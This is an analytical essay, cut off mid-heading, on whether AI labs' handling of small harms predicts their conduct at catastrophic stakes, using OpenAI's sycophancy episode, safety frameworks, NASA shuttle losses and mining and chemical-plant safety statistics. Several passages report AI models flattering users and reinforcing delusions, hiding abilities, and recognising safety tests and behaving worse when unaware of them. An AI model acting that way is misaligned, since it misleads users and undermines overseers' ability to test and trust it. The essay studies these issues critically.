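# Does an AI lab's handling of today's smaller harms predict its conduct when catastrophe is possible?

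## What is the inference, and who draws it?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly face complaints about harmful chatbot replies, mishandled private data and rushed releases. Critics, employees and regulators often treat a lab's response to such complaints as a sign of how it would act if its models could kill many people or escape human control. This is the track-record inference, which uses a lab's handling of limited harms now to predict its conduct when catastrophe is possible.

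Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, drew this inference in a New York Times essay in October 2025, which DT Next republished in India as *Moral hazard*. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems affecting some ChatGPT users and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler had worked on OpenAI's handling of erotic content in 2021, when the company banned erotic uses because it lacked the tools to manage them safely. He wanted proof that the company was now ready.

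Adler starts with OpenAI's record. In spring 2025 the company released, then withdrew, a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. It later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree. Researchers had known about sycophancy for years, and Adler estimates that a check would have cost under $10 in computing power. He then argues that later dangers, such as AI systems that deceive people, will be harder to manage because they are not visible and measurable as mental-health harms are. Some models already recognise tests and hide their abilities. Controlling such systems may require companies to slow down while they invent new methods, but competition pushes them to move faster. After the Chinese start-up DeepSeek made headlines in early 2025, Altman promised to bring some releases forward. Adler concludes that if labs want the public to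 trust them with far more powerful technology, "they must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today."

Read strictly, that sentence is a condition for trust, not a forecast. One can withhold trust from a company without predicting that it will fail. The forecast comes from the comparison of difficulty. A company that skips an easy check on a known problem seems unlikely to do a difficult check on an obscure one. This is a reasonable presumption, though it assumes that the company would treat both as the same sort of problem.

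Altman disputed the reading of the announcement behind such criticism. He described the change as more freedom for adults and denied any retreat from mental-health safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI added that it was building a system to predict users' ages and would default to the under-18 version when in doubt. The company had delayed the feature by April 2026, but it said it did so to concentrate on the model's intelligence and personality, according to The Next Web (2026). A delay for product reasons looks the same from outside as a delay for safety, a recurring difficulty with this kind of evidence.

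### The terms

A low-stakes harm is limited and recoverable for society, though it may be grave for the person who suffers it. One example is a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. Some of these cases involve a death. Adler cites a family that is suing OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide.

The stakes are catastrophic when a lab's decision could lead to mass deaths, society-wide damage or loss of human control over AI. One example is the decision whether to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making and spreading a biological weapon. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks biology first among the areas where people might use AI for mass destruction.

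A lab's conduct is what it decides and does, as distinct from the harm that follows. OpenAI's conduct includes releasing a model without testing it for sycophancy, but not the delusions that some users then developed. The amount of harm depends on luck and how many people are exposed, as well as on the lab's care. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that ChatGPT was approaching 200 million daily users in August 2025 and that around 3 percent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. With that many users, even a careful lab would have some in crisis, so the missing test is better evidence about OpenAI than the number of tragedies.

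A safety framework is a lab's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) describes similar documents from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counted twelve that had done so. Adler also uses these policies as evidence, pointing out that Elon Musk's company xAI published its framework late and that Anthropic softened its commitments. Such lapses are more similar than chatbot content to the conduct one wants to predict, because the broken or weakened promises were about severe risks.

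### Three claims that people run together

The track-record inference has at least three versions:

- The failure claim: a lab that fails on small harms will fail on large ones.
- The success claim: a lab that does well on small harms will do well on large ones.
- The ranking claim: labs keep the same order, from most to least careful, at both levels.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Suppose there are ten labs, six with a bad record on small harms and four with a good one. When catastrophe becomes possible, all six labs with bad records act badly, and so do three of the four with good records. The failure claim, that a bad record predicts bad conduct, is then right about all six labs, but the success claim, that a good record predicts good conduct, is wrong about three of the four. Suppose instead that all four labs with good records act well, and so do three of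 the six with bad records. The success claim is then right every time, but the failure claim is wrong half the time.

In one sense, the failure and success claims are true or false together. If a bad record raises the probability of later failure at all, it follows mathematically that a good record lowers it. In the first example, a lab chosen at random had a 90 percent chance of acting badly and a lab with a good record still had a 75 percent chance, so the good record was informative, but nobody should have relied on it.

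The ranking claim can be true even if the other two are false. The most careful of ten labs may stay the most careful and still fall far short of what the situation requires. It could also happen that every careful lab succeeds and every careless one fails, but the order within each group is reversed. Research that compares companies with one another therefore cannot, by itself, establish how any of them will perform against a fixed standard.

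Adler's premise about visibility supports the failure claim much better than the success claim. If a lab fails on a problem it can see and measure, there is reason to expect trouble with a problem it cannot see. Success on the visible problem is less informative, because the methods that worked may depend on seeing it. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, recognised some of its pre-release safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model internally so that it did not recognise that it was being tested, it behaved worse. A lab could handle every visible harm well and still be misled by safety tests that its model recognises.

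Most of the explicit statements of the inference are versions of the failure claim. Amodei writes that some AI companies have shown disturbing negligence about models that sexualise children, and doubts that those companies will show "either the inclination or the ability" to deal with AI systems that act against human intentions. He runs Anthropic, which competes with those companies, so his claim calls for some caution, but he uses it to argue for laws that would bind Anthropic as well.

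Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It. Their example is xAI, whose chatbot Grok gained a pornographic companion and a US defence contract in the same month. They expect a company to blunder into disaster with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "given the level of competence and seriousness we see today." However, their forecast depends little on the record, because they believe no team using modern methods could build such a system safely. They also accept something like the ranking claim but deny that it offers any comfort, because they think Anthropic benefits from observers who are "grading on a curve."

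Holden Karnofsky explicitly disputes the success claim in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (2023). Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, as Wiblin's later interview notes, proposes a test for any decision that a lab presents as good for humanity: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" Making a model that avoids toxic language and does what users intend is easily justified this way because customers want it anyway, so it is little evidence of what the lab would do when safety and revenue conflict. Karnofsky also does not see restrictions on pornography or misleading images as a key way to reduce the largest risks.

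Karnofsky qualifies his rejection of the inference. If safety measures bring a lab good publicity or help it recruit, then enough people care about the risks for caution to benefit the lab. The measures are then evidence about the pressures on the lab more than about its character, and the forecast depends on whether those pressures would last.

### Willingness and ability

Amodei's phrase separates inclination from ability, whereas the word "fails" alone could mean a lack of either. A lab is willing to be careful if it is ready to accept costs, delays or lost revenue to prevent harm, and able to be careful if it has the knowledge, methods and staff to do so.

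OpenAI's sycophancy problem involves both willingness and ability. OpenAI did not run a known test that costs $10, which shows a lapse of willingness, or at least of attention. But in the post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler also asked what the test would have shown if OpenAI had run it, and whether that would have been enough. Adler feared that preventing AI misbehaviour might be much harder than anyone can yet manage.

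Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in the case only because of that fear. They reject the argument that small social harms now point to larger social harms later, and note that chatbots also do a great deal of good. They are concerned that OpenAI was trying to stop the flattery and could not. Within three days of the faulty update, the company had rewritten the model's standing instructions, and it later changed its training methods. In OpenAI's own tests, its next major model, GPT-5, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent, yet Yudkowsky and Soares still found ChatGPT obsequious in August 2025.

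They also say in advance that a fix would not reassure them, because current training is good at suppressing visible symptoms but leaves the cause in place. This is coherent up to a point, though it can look like a refusal to count any evidence in a lab's favour. If nearly every lab, competent or not, will eventually patch an embarrassing fault, then a long failure to patch is much stronger evidence about a lab than a patch is. But if the failure is evidence against a lab, a patch must be some evidence in its favour, and cutting the rate by more than half is a partial success.

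The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Fines and lawsuits can make an unwilling lab more careful, while a willing lab that lacks the science needs time and research. When catastrophe is possible, unwillingness is the more serious failure. A lab that cannot make a model safe can still decline to build or release it if it is willing to stop, but technical skill does not prevent an unwilling lab from going ahead.

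In a 2023 statement on its plans, OpenAI defended early releases largely as a way to build ability, since the company and society could learn from using weaker systems while the stakes were relatively low. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the pace of releases left too little time for that learning. His deeper doubt was whether companies would be willing to change their behaviour. He compared OpenAI's plan to ExxonMobil promising to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change became a real threat, while carrying on as a normal oil company in the meantime. The plan required companies that were racing now to become "model citizens when the stakes get higher." Alexander granted that an AI company has better reasons than an oil company to switch later, but remained sceptical.

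The same essay draws a lesson from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Few people knew of the fraud, but the company's reputation for cutting corners was common knowledge, and Alexander regretted not giving it more weight. We can't tell from one collapse how many companies with the same reputation never committed fraud.

### Who relies on it, and for what

Which version of the inference someone needs depends on the decision they face. Parents deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot need only a modest one. In *Grok and @grok on X*, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, advises against any use of Grok by teenagers, partly because of xAI's "dismissive response to safety concerns." This advice relies on predicting more harms of the same kind as the present ones, not harms on a larger scale.

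Legislators take the inference further. In *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*, published by his office, the Republican senator Josh Hawley closes a hearing on injured children with the words "these companies cannot be trusted with this power." Hawley also sponsors a bill aimed at catastrophic harms. According to Reason (2025), the bill would require developers of advanced AI to go through a federal programme before deployment or pay $1 million a day, and the programme would recommend responses to superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. Legislators who distrust AI companies because of chatbots can readily use that distrust to argue for such a bill.

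Hawley's Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal instead cites social media firms' failure to regulate themselves as grounds for refusing to trust AI firms (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). His argument depends on the two kinds of firm sharing incentives and needs no judgement about any particular lab. Georgetown Law (2025) describes a letter that 44 state attorneys general sent to AI executives about harm to children, and follow-up letters that the attorneys general of California and Delaware sent to OpenAI's board.

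The failure claim is enough for officials who want to impose rules. Even a weak form of it may do, since they need only doubt that labs will act well unsupervised. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* uses Adler's essay to argue for product liability, under which companies could be held liable in court for the harm their products cause. An official who wanted to exempt a lab from oversight because of its clean record would need the success claim.

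Some critics think present harms deserve attention for their own sake, and don't seek to predict anything from them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw lawmakers' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes.

Employees and investors often choose between labs, so they rely on the ranking claim. It helps them only if the best available lab is good enough. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, whose departure from OpenAI became public in January 2025, called the global race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble." Moving to a more careful competitor would not fully address that complaint. Investors must also ask whether a lab would give up revenue to avoid a catastrophe, and whether they would accept the loss. Karnofsky advises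 labs to settle this early by choosing staff and investors who would support withholding a profitable but dangerous model. People who join because of a lab's record therefore help determine its later conduct, and those drawn by a history of fast releases may object when it tries to stop.

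## Why might small decisions reveal how a lab will make large ones?

Recruitment is only one possible link between a lab's record and its later conduct. The same leaders may make both small and large decisions, using the same procedures. Handling small harms may give a lab practice it needs later, or get it used to lapses. Careful employees may leave after losing small disputes, so fewer of them remain when a large one comes.

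### Shared causes

Small and large decisions can have shared causes, meaning features of the lab that shape both. Suppose a product team wants to release a model on Thursday, and a safety team asks for another week to test whether it flatters users. An executive settles the dispute using a rule about which side has to prove its case, and an earlier budget decision determined how many testers the safety team has. If the same executive, rule and budget apply when the safety team fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the first dispute gives outsiders evidence of how the second will go.

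An essay on jasmi.news blames OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update on a conflict "between safety interests and product goals." In its account, companies test changes on users and ship the ones that raise measures such as thumbs-up ratings, unless they notice an obvious side effect. The essay points out that OpenAI could make the model less obsequious and eventually did. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, see the episode mainly as a lack of ability. If the essay is right, the conflict could easily recur with a dangerous model, because that model will also have a product team and a revenue target.

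The same engineering habits can also cause both small and large harms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an accident at OpenAI in which researchers cleaning up some code reversed the sign of the reward used in training. They meant the model to be helpful and uplifting, but it learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training run. The harm was trivial, but a careless edit and an unattended training run could also coincide while a lab is building a far more capable system.

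NASA, the US space agency, shows how long such causes can last. It lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes both accidents to the same weaknesses: tight budgets imposed by the White House and Congress, pressure to keep to the launch schedule, reviews that endorsed earlier judgements, and a safety organisation too weak to challenge them. NASA's administrators had changed in the 17 years between the accidents. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *System Effects*, the managers responsible for the decision to launch Challenger had also moved to other posts or retired early. The commission that investigated Challenger had called for an independent safety office with authority over all the others. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and its space centres kept local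 safety offices that were funded by the activities they oversaw.

The board concluded that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people. This suggests that an AI lab's record may remain informative after its chief executive leaves, if the release process and financial pressures stay the same. A change to the lab's process is a better reason to discount its past record than a change of managers alone.

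### Practice

A lab that deals with many small harms acquires testers, monitoring tools and people who have withdrawn a model before. OpenAI defended early releases in 2023 largely on this basis, and its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, lists such learning, which it calls iterative deployment, among its core principles.

The argument depends on how AI develops. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from AI systems that solve toy problems to ones that change the world. In that case, a lab can only rehearse for the jump, and it will treat today's systems more cautiously than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI says it did when it withheld the language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to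 "learn from the current system."

By making this argument, OpenAI commits itself to a version of the track-record inference. If learning from today's systems makes later ones safe, a lab that learns little now is less likely to build safe systems later. An observer should therefore look at what a lab learned from its failures, because a lab that failed, found the cause and rebuilt its tests may be better prepared than one that has never had a failure to study.

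OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of such learning. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The case supports starting small, but because the failures appeared during internal use, it does little to show that a lab must release a model to the public to learn.

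Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 post. He argued that the post tilts OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, the company may be practising the wrong skill. Repeated launches and withdrawals teach a lab how to recall a product, but a lab whose model could help start a pandemic needs to be able to refuse a launch on incomplete evidence, because a recall would come too late.

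### Habituation

People can get used to lapses that do no visible damage. When this happens in an organisation, Vaughan calls it the normalisation of deviance, an idea she developed by studying the Challenger launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to find misconduct, because the official inquiry seemed to describe managers who knowingly gambled with safety. In the archives she found instead that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it.

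The trouble began with the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. When it did, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and flights continued. That decision led them to expect erosion that they had previously seen as a departure from the design, and each safe return seemed to confirm that they had understood the problem. When they found worse erosion, they widened the range they counted as normal.

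In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and hot gas eroded the first seal in a booster joint and reached the second. The engineers realised they needed data on the effect of cold, but gave the work low priority because they thought such weather was unlikely to return. It returned a year later, and on the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F but had no test results to prove the danger. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Challenger took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

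On this account, an organisation can reach a reckless decision through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to the people taking them. Suppose a model behaves oddly in testing, the lab releases it anyway and nothing terrible happens. The odd behaviour could then become the baseline for judging the next model. An observer who fears habituation should therefore pay less attention to the number of lapses than to whether the lab relaxes its standard after each one.

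The Columbia board found the same pattern in NASA's response to foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle during launch. Managers came to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue, until a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The board's finding is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes.

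Vaughan's account also limits what a critic can infer from tolerated lapses. During the same years, NASA always stopped flying to repair faults it recognised as clear threats to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. A critic who concluded from the O-rings that NASA would ignore such a crack would have been wrong. NASA was strict about dangers it classed as serious, but it had mistakenly left the O-rings out of that class. Similarly, a lab might halt at once for a model that gives clear help with a biological weapon, yet gradually get into trouble by accepting models that detect safety tests a little more often in each version.

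Hendrycks and colleagues use the loss of Challenger to warn AI developers that disasters can happen even without competition, since the space race had largely faded by 1986. But Vaughan argues that deadlines and NASA's need to secure annual funding from Congress played a large part in the accident. A lab without rivals would still face similar pressures if it had investors to satisfy.

Psychologists have looked for a similar drift in individuals. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by David Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another received nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per answer in the third. For the rest, the rate rose from $0.25 to $1 and then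 to $2.50. The researchers used hidden codes on the worksheets to detect cheating. The students whose pay rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, note that this group cheated most in the final round, when all the students stood to gain the same amount per answer. The gradual increase in pay therefore seems to have affected how much students cheated, as well as the amount they could gain.

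That looks relevant to AI labs, whose stakes also rise from one model to the next. Yet Nils Köbis and colleagues found something close to the opposite in four studies, summarised by the same association in *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*. Participants played executives bidding for a construction contract. Some could immediately bribe an official with a private holiday, while others first had to offer a banquet, which bought a smaller advantage. Players were much more likely to bribe the official when they could offer the holiday immediately. The researchers suggest people find a single large wrong easier to excuse than a series of them. If so, a record of resisting small temptations would offer limited protection against a sudden large one.

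Neither result should carry much weight. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that only about 38 percent of the significant findings would hold up if the studies were repeated exactly. The experiments also test something different from what Vaughan describes. Students who overpay themselves know that they are cheating, whereas NASA's engineers believed that they had done everything the rules required. In an AI lab, sincere drift may be harder to catch than deliberate cheating, because nobody involved believes they have done anything wrong.

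### Selection

Small disputes can also help cause a lab's later conduct, as well as reveal it, by changing who works there. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a rushed release, and a quarter of the remaining objectors resign each time they lose a dispute. If the lab replaces them with people who would not object, about 17 objectors are left after three lost disputes. The next rushed release will then meet less resistance, even though nobody has changed their mind.

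Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this is happening. Adler and Brundage both left OpenAI and later criticised it in public, but two critics tell us little about the views of the colleagues who stayed. Employees also leave for reasons unrelated to safety. A better measure would be whether a lab's cautious staff leave at a higher rate than its other staff, and whether they leave after losing arguments.

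NASA's experience suggests that the people an organization selects may matter less than how it is structured, since new managers under the same pressures repeated their predecessors' mistake. A safety team can also shrink without anyone resigning in protest. NASA cut its safety staff and gave more of the work to contractors, so it had less expertise of its own and relied more on the contractors' judgement.

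### How far should a failure move a forecast?

Even if these mechanisms are real, a critic needs to know how much to conclude from a particular failure. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all labs are careful and half are careless, and that a careful lab mishandles a given small harm 30 percent of the time and a careless lab 60 percent. A failure is then twice as probable if the lab is careless. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, is therefore 2.

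If 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones each handle one small harm, and 30 of the careful labs and 60 of the careless ones fail, then 30 of the 90 labs that failed are careful. One failure therefore lowers the probability that a lab is careful from 50 to 33 percent. Three independent failures are eight times as likely at a careless lab as at a careful one, so they lower the probability to one in nine, or 11 percent.

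So far the critic has only estimated which type of lab this is. To forecast the lab's conduct, the critic must also assume how each type acts at catastrophic stakes. Suppose careful labs then act adequately 80 percent of the time and careless labs 30 percent. With no record, the forecast is the average of the two, 55 percent. After one failure, the lab has a one-third chance of being careful and a two-thirds chance of being careless, so the forecast falls to 47 percent. After three failures, it falls to 36 percent.

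Suppose instead that the two types act almost alike when catastrophe is possible, with careful labs acting adequately 60 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent. The forecast again starts at 55 percent, but three failures now lower it only to 51 percent.

| Record | Probability that the lab is careful | Forecast of adequate conduct (80% and 30%) | Forecast of adequate conduct (60% and 50%) |
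|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| One failure | 33% | 47% | 53% |
| Three independent failures | 11% | 36% | 51% |
| Three failures that all follow from one cause | 33% | 47% | 53% |

The critic is equally sure in both versions that the lab is careless, but the versions differ in how much carelessness affects later conduct. If *p* is the probability that the lab is careful, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which careful and careless labs act adequately when catastrophe is possible, the forecast probability that the lab will act adequately is *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*). A lab's record can change only *p*, and the larger the gap between *a* and *b*, the more that change affects the forecast. Predicting a lab's conduct from its record therefore takes two inferences, one from its acts to the type of lab it is and another from that type to its later acts. Most public argument about AI labs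 concerns the first inference, but even extensive evidence of carelessness supports only a weak forecast if the second is weak.

The last row of the table shows why a list of failures can mislead. Suppose a lab cancels one review and three harmful features slip through. If the first failure would have led to the other two in either type of lab, those two add no information, and the likelihood ratio remains 2. In real cases, later failures will often add some information, but less than independent failures would. Suppose that after the first failure, each further one has a probability of 60 percent in a careful lab and 80 percent in a careless one. Three failures then give a ratio of about 3.6 and, using the 80 and 30 percent rates, a forecast of 41 percent. Ten complaints about one rushed launch are therefore much weaker evidence than ten about separate launches.

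Successes count as well. If a lab mishandles three of ten independent harms, its failure rate is what would be expected of a careful lab. The probability that it is careful rises to 86 percent, and the forecast rises to 73 percent. A critic who had heard only about the three failures would have forecast 36 percent. Outsiders are likely to make this mistake because the harms a lab prevents seldom become news.

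The example treats each lab's type as fixed, but only the shared-cause mechanism comes close to justifying this. Habituation and selection can make a careful lab careless, so a run of recent failures may deserve more weight than the same number spread over many years. Practice can make a careless lab careful, so old failures should count for less if the lab has since fixed their causes. Separately, the gap between *a* and *b* could be small if a lab's incentives, attention or decision-makers change as catastrophe becomes possible.

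## Do minor accidents and violations forewarn of disasters in other industries?

AI labs have made few decisions at catastrophic stakes, so there is little data on how their conduct in those decisions compares with their handling of smaller harms. Mines, chemical plants, airlines and nuclear power stations have recorded both minor and deadly failures for decades. Researchers have used these records to test whether minor failures predict deadly ones, and their answers range from a modest yes to a slight no. Most of the records cover harms rather than conduct, so luck and exposure affect the figures for both minor and deadly failures.

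### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents forewarn of large ones comes mainly from Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, who published it in 1931. He analyzed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top and, at the base, the 300 near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

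The triangle combines the claim that small and large accidents occur in a steady proportion with the claim that they have the same causes, so a company that removes the causes of its near misses will also prevent deaths. Prediction depends on the second claim, which does not follow from the first. Suppose ten factories together record 290 cuts from hand tools and ten deaths from boiler explosions. The ratio is Heinrich's 29 to 1, but safer tools would not prevent explosions, and a factory's number of cuts would not show whether its boiler was about to explode.

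Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, review later objections to Heinrich's triangle. His original data are no longer available, so nobody can confirm or refute his ratio, and his categories were too loose for anyone to repeat the work exactly. A study of medication errors in healthcare found no fixed ratio. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without forewarning from smaller events. Some researchers found that minor and fatal accidents have different causes, while others found consistent ones.

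Another problem is that earlier researchers mostly derived their ratios from whole industries or large groups of workplaces. A critic of one company needs to know whether that company's small accidents help predict its own future, and an industry-wide ratio cannot show this.

### Following the same mine from year to year

Yorio and Moore, who worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, therefore followed individual mines. American mines must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, gas explosions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody is hurt. The researchers tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, using 27,446 mines that had operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Deaths were rare, with 668 cases of a mine having at least one in a year,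 or roughly one case for every 300 years of mine operation.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change when a predictor rises by one unit. Mine deaths are so rare that their odds and probability are nearly equal, so an odds ratio of 2 means about twice the risk. The last column below adjusts for the hours people worked at the mine and for the other three kinds of incident.

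| One more incident of this kind in the previous year | Incidents in the data | Odds ratio for a death, without controls | Odds ratio for a death, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

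Without controls, each kind of incident predicts deaths, and a disabling injury raises the odds of one more than sixfold. Much of this is probably due to mine size, since a mine with a thousand workers will have more accidents of every kind than a mine with ten, even if its managers are just as careful. With the controls, a disabling injury still raises the odds by 37 percent and a near miss by 2 percent, but the two middle categories no longer predict deaths.

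A 37 percent increase would take a mine with average risk from about one death in 300 years to one in 220. An inspector could use that information to decide which mine to visit first. But one disabling injury at a mine doesn't make a death there likely, since the great majority of mines with such an injury will get through the next year without a death.

A near miss raises the odds much less than a disabling injury does, but near misses are far more common, and each one multiplies the odds. With the controls, about 16 near misses raise the odds as much as one disabling injury. Yorio and Moore put the number at 83 without the controls, but they seem to have divided where they should have multiplied the odds ratios. The correct figure is about 25.

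Yorio and Moore suspected that lost-day injuries had no effect because the category combines injuries that keep a worker out for one day with those that keep a worker out for six months. They found a clearer pattern when they grouped mines by total lost or restricted days instead. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. The ratio was 1.75 for mines with 17 to 100 days, and there was no difference for mines with 16 or fewer. This looks more like a triangle, but Yorio and Moore chose the boundaries after trying several on the same data, which may explain some of the neatness. They conclude that fewer small incidents should mean fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion.

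Near misses may have predicted deaths when ordinary injuries did not because about three quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. A roof fall that lands on an empty floor differs from a fatal one mainly in where people were standing, while an ordinary injury such as a strained back has much less in common with a mine death.

Roof falls may also predict deaths partly because they happen in underground mines, which could be more dangerous however well they are run. The study does not rule this out, because it does not control for the type of mine. Almost half of the mines produced sand and gravel, typically from open pits that have no roof to fall. If this explanation is right, the near misses are evidence about a mine's geology as well as its management. In *The “safety triangle”* (2018), an account of the study in the trade magazine ISHN, Yorio described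 the search for common causes as a task for future research.

### Safe workers in dangerous plants

The type of site matters even more in the chemical industry, where a worker can slip on a wet floor and a chemical release can poison the neighbourhood. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases from the hazardous process. Many managers have believed that a plant good at one will be good at the other, because both come from a culture of care. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) tested that belief in *Linking OII and RMP data* and found only weak evidence for it.

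The researchers linked two sets of US government records for 1996 to 2000, one of injuries and illnesses that employers reported to the workplace safety regulator and one of accidents at sites that store large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals. They matched 1,086 sites and looked first at major accidents, meaning those that caused a death, environmental damage, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors or at least $100,000 of property damage. Fifty-three sites had had at least one.

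Those 53 sites reported 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year, 24 percent fewer than the 3.46 reported at the other sites. An investor who favored sites with low injury rates would therefore have been slightly more likely to choose one that had a major accident.

The hazard of the plant was a confounder because it influenced both injuries and explosions, which distorted the relationship between them. The sites with the most injuries included many poultry processors, where the work is hard on the body but the stock of dangerous chemicals is fairly small. Petrochemical plants had fewer injuries but much more material that could explode. The relationship therefore does not mean that injuries protect a plant from explosions.

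To correct for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each site a hazard score. For every listed chemical, they took the largest amount on site and counted how many times the legal reporting threshold must be doubled to reach it, then added up the counts. A site with one chemical at four times the threshold scores 2, and so does a site with two chemicals each at twice the threshold. Sites with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates.

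When the researchers compared sites with similar scores, they no longer found that sites with fewer injuries had more accidents, but they could not show that those sites had fewer accidents either. For process accidents that injured someone, the *p*-value was .14, meaning that if injury rates had no bearing on accidents, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 14 percent of the time. For the other major accidents, the *p*-value was .091, and the pattern had no consistent direction. Both values are above the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance. Separate analyses of food plants and chemical plants also found no significant link.

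Elliott and colleagues then tested two hypotheses that resemble the success and failure claims about AI labs. The first was that good everyday safety is "sufficient", meaning that sites with low injury rates have a below-average risk of major accidents. They found no support for this. The second was that it is "necessary", meaning that sites with high injury rates have an above-average risk. They found limited support for this, as sites with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers seemed more likely to have a process accident that hurt someone, though this too could be chance.

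A bad injury record can be much more informative than a good one if the extra risk is concentrated at the worst sites. Suppose the risk of a major accident is 10 percent at the tenth of sites with the most injuries and 5 percent everywhere else. The worst sites then have twice the risk of the others. But the average over all sites is 5.5 percent, so a site outside the worst tenth is only half a percentage point safer than average, and one with an excellent record is no safer than one with a mediocre record. If AI labs are like this, it makes sense to worry about the labs that handle smaller harms worst, but a good record should not be very reassuring.

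The study cannot settle the question. With only 53 sites in the major-accident group, it could easily have missed a moderate link. Most of the accidents were also far smaller than the disasters that prompted the research, and only three of the 1,086 sites had a process accident that killed anyone.

### Texas City and what the industry counted afterwards

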